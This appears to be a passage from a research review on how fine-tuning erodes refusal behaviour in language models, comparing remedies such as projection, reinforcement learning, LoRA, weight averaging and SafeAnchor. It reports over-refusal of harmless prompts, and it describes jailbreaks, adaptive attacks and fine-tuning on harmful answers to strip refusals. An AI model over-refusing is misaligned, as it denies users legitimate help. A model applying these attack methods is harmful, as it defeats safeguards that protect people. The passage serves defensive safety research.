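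The paper's summary score makes the method look better than these results do. It rises from 34.0 to 42.7 for Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 for Llama. But it averages the percentage change on ten tests, so a small change in a very low score can raise or lower the average a lot. SimpleQA, where neither model ever got more than about 4% of the questions right, accounts for about six sevenths of Qwen's improvement. If SimpleQA were left out, projection would lower Llama's summary score. Sun and colleagues advise reading the summary alongside the separate tests.

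Their other experiments show that the protection is narrow. Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after preference training with only the helpfulness gradient, compared with 3.2% with only the truthfulness gradient. The gradients also go out of date. When the researchers calculated them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5%, no better than with ordinary training. EWC also measures importance only once, so it may have the same problem.

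Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a similar projection to safety training by reinforcement learning. They report strong safety without a loss of accuracy in math, code or following instructions, using 40% of a public safety dataset and no large set of general examples. The two projection methods suggest that safety training damages skills partly through the same kind of interference that later erodes refusals. Sun and colleagues also list other causes of the damage, including poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

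## Does staying close to the earlier model prevent the loss?

Training that keeps a model close to its earlier version usually reduces the loss of refusals, but doesn't reliably prevent it. According to a 2025 theory of ordinary forgetting, how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its outputs on the new task from the earlier model's. If the same is true of refusals, developers could protect them without any safety data by choosing a training method that changes those outputs less.

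### How far the outputs move

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures this distance as the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs, averaged over prompts from the new task.

Suppose the old model solves math problems in prose 80% of the time and as a list 20% of the time, always correctly. If training changes the split to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.03. If training changes it to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.36. Both new models still solve every problem, but the theory predicts that the second has forgotten much more about other things.

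Supervised fine-tuning can easily produce the larger change, because the model has to imitate whatever style the examples use. Reinforcement learning favors the correct solutions that the model already writes. If a model gives a correct prose solution 60% of the time, a correct list 20% and a wrong answer 20%, removing the wrong answers leaves 75% prose and 25% lists, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the old one. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent.

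### Testing the theory

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of runs each of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, and the drop was largest when that task was math. None of the benchmarks tested refusals.

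To find the cause, the researchers took a small network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing and trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method they used. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34%, or 58% when weighted by Fisher information. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

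The researchers also identified the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solutions it finds, which supervised training can also reach with the right examples.

### Why a model's own outputs help

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a larger model's answers to exam questions raised its accuracy on such questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. The other tasks included two safety tests, but the average doesn't show what happened to refusals.

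Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Forgetting depended instead on how recently the model had generated its training examples. As a model changes, its old answers become less typical of it. Training on correct answers the original model had generated in advance still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

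Chen and colleagues explain the gap with a simulation in which the probability distribution over the model's responses has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training moves probability from the old-knowledge peak to the new examples, while reinforcement learning mostly shifts the new-task peak toward them. But reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. When the distribution had only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training.

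KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own earlier answers to exam questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks. Training it on a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 but a loss of only 11.9 points.

### Refusals after reinforcement learning

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) directly tested the safety of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a math answer or a piece of code is correct. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 points across six trained models and five sets of harmful prompts. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it rose by 25 points.

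However, three of the six models started from pretrained versions, which had no safety training to lose. These are the rates of harmful answers on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, in percent:

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 (two methods) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
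| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on math | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on math | 9.9 | 15.7 |

On this set, only the pretrained math model improved. All three aligned models became slightly less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model still did far better than its two supervised counterparts, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%, but those two were trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports that supervised training on math reasoning made a smaller Qwen model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

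Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if a response's safety is unrelated to its chance of earning the reward. But they derive the best response to each prompt separately, which assumes that training on math cannot affect the answer to a harmful request. In a real model, the answers to both kinds of prompt depend on the same weights, so the proof leaves out interference, the main cause of ordinary forgetting.

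Other studies report mixed results. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to answer questions by searching. The models still refused direct harmful requests as firmly as before, and Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100 after the training, compared with 91.8 before it. But when the models searched before they had a chance to refuse, their queries were much less safe than the original models' queries.

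In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found more damage. With neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for ordinary aligned models, 31.4 for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and 41.9 for those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The models trained by reinforcement learning also refused 15.8% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%. But at least one of them had started from a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Distilled models refused 32.0% of these questions, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the over-refusal.

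Reinforcement learning seems to damage direct refusals much less than supervised fine-tuning does, but the aligned models that Cho and colleagues tested still lost a little safety.

### LoRA and flatter solutions

A developer can also limit how training changes the weights. LoRA does this by allowing only low-rank changes, and ASAM by favoring flatter solutions. Guo and colleagues tried both on Alpaca, with these results for the released models, in percent:

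| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: standard | 75.4 | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama: LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama: ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen: standard | 63.6 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen: LoRA | 4.5 | 9.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen: ASAM | 32.7 | 60.3 | 61.9 |

ASAM's protection had almost disappeared by 5,000 examples. With LoRA, Qwen was still well protected, but Llama answered almost half of the harmful requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also warns that fine-tuning with LoRA often compromises safety.

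The result after 100 examples may make LoRA look better than it is, because a model that has barely learned a new task has had little chance to forget the old one. That run updated the weights only about 20 times, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how well any of the models learned to respond like the Alpaca examples.

### Learning rate and weight averaging

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the reported damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update, and trained for longer when learning was slower.

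They also tried keeping a running average of the weights:

average ← *η* × average + (1 − *η*) × current weights

The average starts at the original weights, and *η* sets how much of the previous average to keep. These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning on Dolly, in percent. Jailbreaks are harmful requests worded to get around refusals:

| Model and requests | Ordinary settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
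|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: plain | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: jailbreaks | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: plain | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: jailbreaks | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3: plain | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3: jailbreaks | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 |

Both methods preserved most refusals of plain requests, without any safety data. Jailbreaks still worked at least 37% of the time, but the comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of that was due to fine-tuning. The best settings also lowered scores on complicated harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, while averaging lowered them by at most about 4.

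The formula does not explain why averaging works so well. With *η* at 0.25, the value that worked best for Llama, the original weights would make up only about a millionth of the average after ten updates. The average would closely follow the current weights and have no lasting tendency to keep the model near the original. Either the procedure differed from the published formula or the benefit has some other source.

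### Close on which prompts?

The main weakness of the KL theory, when applied to safety, is that it measures closeness on prompts from the new task, which usually include no harmful requests. In the earlier two-weight model, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) give the same output on the new input, (1, 0). On the old input, (1, 1), the first pair outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A model can therefore match its earlier version perfectly on the new task and still have lost the old behavior. KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only to the extent that training tends to change new-task outputs and old behavior together.

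Kini and colleagues found that KL divergence between models can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. They compared a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary aligned model of the same size. The divergence was 8.5 on questions about current events and 346 on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Part of this gap may come from response length, because the divergence adds up over every token. Even on the toxic prompts, divergence did not predict harm well. A distilled model had a slightly higher divergence, 357, but distilled models' average toxicity was only 2.6 points above that of ordinary aligned models.

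Distillation on stored safety prompts avoids this problem by keeping the model close to its earlier version on harmful requests. Researchers could test whether closeness on the new task is enough by repeating the experiments in *RL's Razor* with a test of refusals, measuring KL divergence on both the new task's prompts and harmful requests. If divergence on the new task predicted the loss of refusals as well as it predicts the loss of other skills, there would be a stronger case that the loss of refusals is ordinary forgetting.

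### How much comes from harsh training?

Harsh settings seem to account for more than half of the measured damage in most of these comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that better settings reduced the attack success rate on plain requests by 63% to 79% after training on Dolly, and by 56% for Llama-2 trained on Alpaca. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA prevented 96% of the rise in Qwen's attack success rate after training on 5,000 examples, but only 41% of the rise in Llama's.

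Many published experiments use a single fixed setting. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that researchers have rarely explored the learning rate or the optimizer. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose and then leveled off as they increased the learning rate above 0.00005, the rate that Guo and colleagues used for standard fine-tuning.

But gentler training can also teach the model less. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate gave better accuracy on most new tasks, and that Mistral lost much of its safety even at a rate of 0.00002. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training at a low rate caused less forgetting but never performed as well on the new task as training at a higher rate, even with more passes through the data. Kim and colleagues report little such drawback, but they judged their models on general instruction following,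 which an aligned model can do before any fine-tuning, so their test could miss a failure to learn something new.

Harsh training can't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals more than general knowledge. When Llama was fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its MMLU score fell by only 3.3 points, while the success rate of attacks on it rose by 38.6 points.

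## How does keeping a safety behavior differ from keeping a task?

Most of the differences that researchers point to between safety behavior and an ordinary task concern the stakes, how to measure success, or who holds the data. For example, safety behavior is harder to measure than task performance, and a small loss of it can matter far more. Only three differences affect how fine-tuning changes the weights: harmful requests arrive without a label, new data may contradict refusals, and similar requests may need opposite responses. Ordinary continual learning has versions of all three.

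### Averages and worst cases

A forgetting score compares averages. If a model's accuracy on science questions drops from 95% to 94%, few users will notice. With safety, a single failure can be serious, and a widely used model gets a great many requests. If it answers harmfully with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails 1% of the time therefore fails at least once in 100 tries with a probability of 63%.

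Small changes in the average can hide large changes in this risk. Suppose fine-tuning raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. The forgetting score is 0.006, which is too small to detect reliably with a few hundred test requests, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries rises from about 10% to 50%. Even a perfect test result is weak evidence that a model never fails. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 240 harmful requests, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 240 about 9% of the time.

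Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a separate failure probability for each request and call the highest one the worst-query risk. Two models with the same average failure rate can have very different worst-query risks. One might fail 1% of the time on every request, while the other always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Someone who repeats a single request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure from the first model, whichever request they choose. Repetition makes no difference with the second model, because it fails either every time or never on a given request.

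The worst-query risk grows fairly predictably with the number of requests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Making such forecasts before and after fine-tuning could reveal a rise in rare failures that ASR misses.

The continual-learning setting closest to keeping a safety behavior is safe continual reinforcement learning, where an agent such as a robot learns a series of tasks while keeping some quantity, such as damage, below a limit. Even this field mostly works with averages. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which it should break as rarely as possible, and studies only the soft kind.

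People judge safety by its worst cases because of the harm a failure can do, but the kind of forgetting is the same. A hospital could also judge a model that translates drug labels by its worst mistakes, and that choice wouldn't affect how fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

### Requests outside the test set

A typical benchmark tests a task on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Harmful requests are not limited to the kinds seen in training, and attackers look for wording that gets past the model.

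Even with fixed lists of plainly worded requests, the measured loss depends on the list. Across Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's six task orders, Llama-3-8B's ASR rose by 28 points on HarmBench but only 12 on AdvBench. A remedy can also look better on one list than on another. After replay that trained Llama to reproduce stored responses and match the original logits, its ASR on HarmBench was 1.1%, well below the original 5.8%. On the harmful requests in OR-Bench, it was 4.7%, slightly above the original 4.1%.

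The researchers caution that testing with fixed requests doesn't measure how well a model resists adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model. They suggest trying optimized suffixes (strings added to a request to defeat refusals) and attacks spread over several turns. Adaptive attacks are a particular problem for replay because the stored examples cover only the requests that someone thought to include.

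Ordinary tasks are open-ended too. Nobody can list every science question, so a science test is also just a sample. But unlike a science test, a safety behavior faces attackers who search for requests that make it fail, and the standard continual-learning scenarios include no such opponent. An attacker who only writes requests doesn't change the weights, so the search exposes damage from fine-tuning along with any gaps that were there before.

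### A condition on every task

Safety is also a condition on how a model does every task, including new ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) formalizes this with two conditions. The agent's expected reward on each earlier task must stay within a small tolerance of the best it achieved there. Its expected cost must stay below a limit, both on the earlier tasks and on the current one. For a language model, the second condition means that after fine-tuning on chemistry, the model should refuse harmful chemistry requests of kinds its safety training never covered.

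In one simulation by Coursey and colleagues, a robot arm learns to operate objects such as faucets and buttons without tipping over a coffee mug. An agent trained with CPO, a standard method for safe learning, tipped the mug over much more often when it switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule had not changed. The same thing happened when it later returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgot the rule. The first increase could instead be a failure to generalize, since the agent had never practiced avoiding the mug while pressing a button, but that explains the second increase less easily, because by then the agent had already trained on the button.

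Protecting task performance does not always protect safety. In another simulation, of a many-legged robot with a speed limit, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the loss of reward from forgetting but not the number of speed violations. However, the robot had never learned to respect the limit, so EWC had no safe behavior to preserve.

Two papers from April 2026 treat safety in language models as a constraint of this kind. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* distinguishes the problem from standard continual learning and requires the weights to stay within a safe region throughout training, not only at the end. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, set a floor after every task:

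*S*ₜ ≥ (1 − *ε*)*S*₀

Here *S*₀ is the original safety score, *S*ₜ is the score after task *t*, and *ε* is a small tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with these results:

| Method | Safety score | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Standard LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
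| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

O-LoRA is a continual-learning method that keeps the weight changes for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks. It did little to preserve safety behavior, probably because the model had learned that behavior before the first task.

SafeAnchor removes the part of each update that lies in the directions most important for safety. It also keeps the model's outputs on 500 safety examples close to their earlier values, and retrains on those examples if refusals fall by more than 5%. These steps are forms of gradient projection, distillation and replay, so SafeAnchor's success suggests that continual-learning methods work for safety when there is a safety behavior to protect.

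The final score was 93.2% of the original, which meets the floor only if *ε* is at least 6.8%. The score also averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so an improvement in one could hide a decline in another.

Like safety behaviors, some ordinary skills have to hold on every task. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical records should still write grammatical sentences. A behavior that has to hold on every task has more chances to fail, but this does not change how interference works.

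### Requests without a label

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, classify continual-learning problems by what the network knows about the task when it is tested. They illustrate the scenarios with a network that learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time:

- In task-incremental learning, the network knows which pair a digit belongs to and only has to choose between the two.
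- In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't know the pair, but the same two answers work for every pair. Here they amount to "even" and "odd".
- In class-incremental learning, it doesn't know the pair and has to choose among all ten digits.

The average accuracies, in percent, show how much the scenario matters:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
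| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Replay of generated images, with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

Safety seems to fall between domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. If the decision is whether to refuse or answer, safety is domain-incremental, because the same two options apply to every subject. But ordinary fine-tuning data contain almost no refusals, much as each new pair of digits in class-incremental learning includes none of the earlier ones. Safety is not task-incremental, because a harmful request arrives in the same chat as a request for a recipe, with nothing to mark it as harmful.

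Real requests don't divide neatly into tasks. For example, a harmful request may be part of a coding problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that the three scenarios of continual learning also apply when there are no clear boundaries between tasks.

Without a task label, a developer can't give each task its own weights, and penalties such as EWC become much less effective. EWC was also the weakest method for preserving refusals after math training. But the results for LwF differed between the two settings. It protected refusals well after harmless fine-tuning but almost completely failed in the class-incremental test. A developer could try to supply the missing label with a classifier that sends harmful requests to an untouched copy of the aligned model, but safety would then depend on the classifier.

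The missing task label affects how the weights change. A network given a label can keep separate output weights for each task, but a language model uses the same output weights for every task, so any training can interfere with refusals, just as it can with translation or arithmetic.

### Data that contradict refusals

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can fine-tune it to answer harmful requests in full, which directly contradicts its safety training. Benchmark tasks seldom contradict one another in this way. No standard benchmark involves training a network to recognize a 2 and then training it to call the same image a 3.

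*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that learning contradictory facts also damages unrelated knowledge. The researchers taught the small language model GPT-2 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing, and its accuracy on the original facts stayed at about 93%. They then taught it facts that contradicted the second set, such as a different native language for the same person. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell below 60% even with only 10 to 100 contradictory facts. Limiting the changes to neurons that earlier training had hardly used did not prevent the damage. Larger models, including one with 6 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

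With full fine-tuning, the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory facts, so longer training could explain some of the damage. But contradictory facts also did much more damage when the researchers used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact. A simpler explanation is that a model confident in one answer makes a large error when it is trained on another. Error and overlap would then explain this damage, as they explain forgetting in small networks.

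Contradiction therefore changes what happens to the weights, and it helps explain why A-GEM and LwF protect refusals less well when enough of the fine-tuning data are harmful. But this effect is not unique to safety, since the contradicted information consisted of ordinary facts.

Unlike an ordinary fact, a safety behavior may face an attacker who deliberately chooses training examples that contradict it. Clemente and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal activity and gradients to tell whether a fact was new, familiar or contradictory to the model, and it was right about 95% of the time. A fine-tuning service could try to screen customers' data in a similar way, but an attacker would have a reason to write examples that pass the screen.

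### Rules that change

Remedies that keep a model close to its earlier version also keep that version's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model, for example, complied with harmful requests, and their Llama model refused harmless ones. Measures of closeness to the earlier model have the same problem, because correcting a fault also registers as drift.

Safety rules also change. *PolicyAlign* (2026) points out that new safety requirements usually appear as policy documents, before anyone has written training examples for them. For instance, governments urgently issued safety policies after the rapid rise of the AI agent OpenClaw, but little good training data existed for those policies. PolicyAlign therefore starts from the document. A strong language model writes situations where the policy applies, and the target model learns the policy through self-distillation, using responses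 it generates itself.

Safety behavior therefore needs to be changeable as well as stable. A new rule may contradict an old one, for example by allowing medical questions that the model used to refuse. If refusals behave like the facts in Clemente and colleagues' experiments, teaching the new rule could weaken unrelated refusals. Training models to answer harmless prompts that they tended to refuse has had a similar effect.

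Ordinary knowledge changes too, as when doctors revise their guidelines. Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should keep the old information with its context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. For both safety behavior and ordinary knowledge, the difficulty is choosing what to preserve. Fine-tuning will interfere with the chosen behavior in the same way whether or not the choice was right.

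### Missing safety data

Replay, A-GEM and EWC all need examples of the old task. Someone who downloads an open model usually doesn't have its developer's safety data, but in the commercial fine-tuning service that Alssum and colleagues describe, the provider runs the training and already has the data.

Continual-learning researchers have long worked under this restriction. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) studies networks that may not store any raw data. One solution, the replay method in the digit experiment, is to train a second network to generate imitations of the old images.

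Substitutes for the developers' original safety data are easier to find for language models, because anyone can collect public lists of harmful requests and record how the aligned model responds. Guo, Wu and Yiu used 500 public examples instead of the original data, as did Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. But public lists may not cover everything a developer taught the model, such as company rules on election information or medical advice.

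A developer can also limit the loss of safety behavior without safety examples by selecting which of the new examples to train on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of 16.6% after ordinary training on four tasks in sequence. Training only on examples with gradients near the median reduced this to 6.0%, and training only on those with the smallest gradients reduced it to 3.0%. Using the smallest gradients lowered the average score on the new tasks by a further 1.8 points.

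Missing data is a practical obstacle rather than a different kind of forgetting.

### Helping and refusing

A network that learns to recognize cats and then trucks can, in principle, improve at one without getting worse at the other. But when a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, a lower attack success rate (ASR) can come with more refusals of harmless requests, as it did for Mistral after replay. Neither a forgetting score for refusals nor the scores on new tasks would measure this over-refusal.

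Safe reinforcement learning has the same trade-off. In Coursey and colleagues' coffee-mug simulation, the CPO agent completed 85% of its tasks. Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a penalty for breaking the safety rule, avoided the jumps in violations but completed only 14%. The method with the fewest violations completed 1%, which gave the robot arm few chances to tip over a mug.

Many ordinary classifiers have the same tradeoff. A stricter spam filter, for example, catches more spam but also blocks more real mail. The two goals are compatible in principle, because a good enough filter could tell spam from real mail, just as a good enough model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

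The conflict does affect how training changes the weights, because similar requests can need opposite responses. Training a model on a question about killing a computer process can easily change how it responds to a question about killing a person. An image classifier would have the same problem if it learned two similar dog breeds one after the other.
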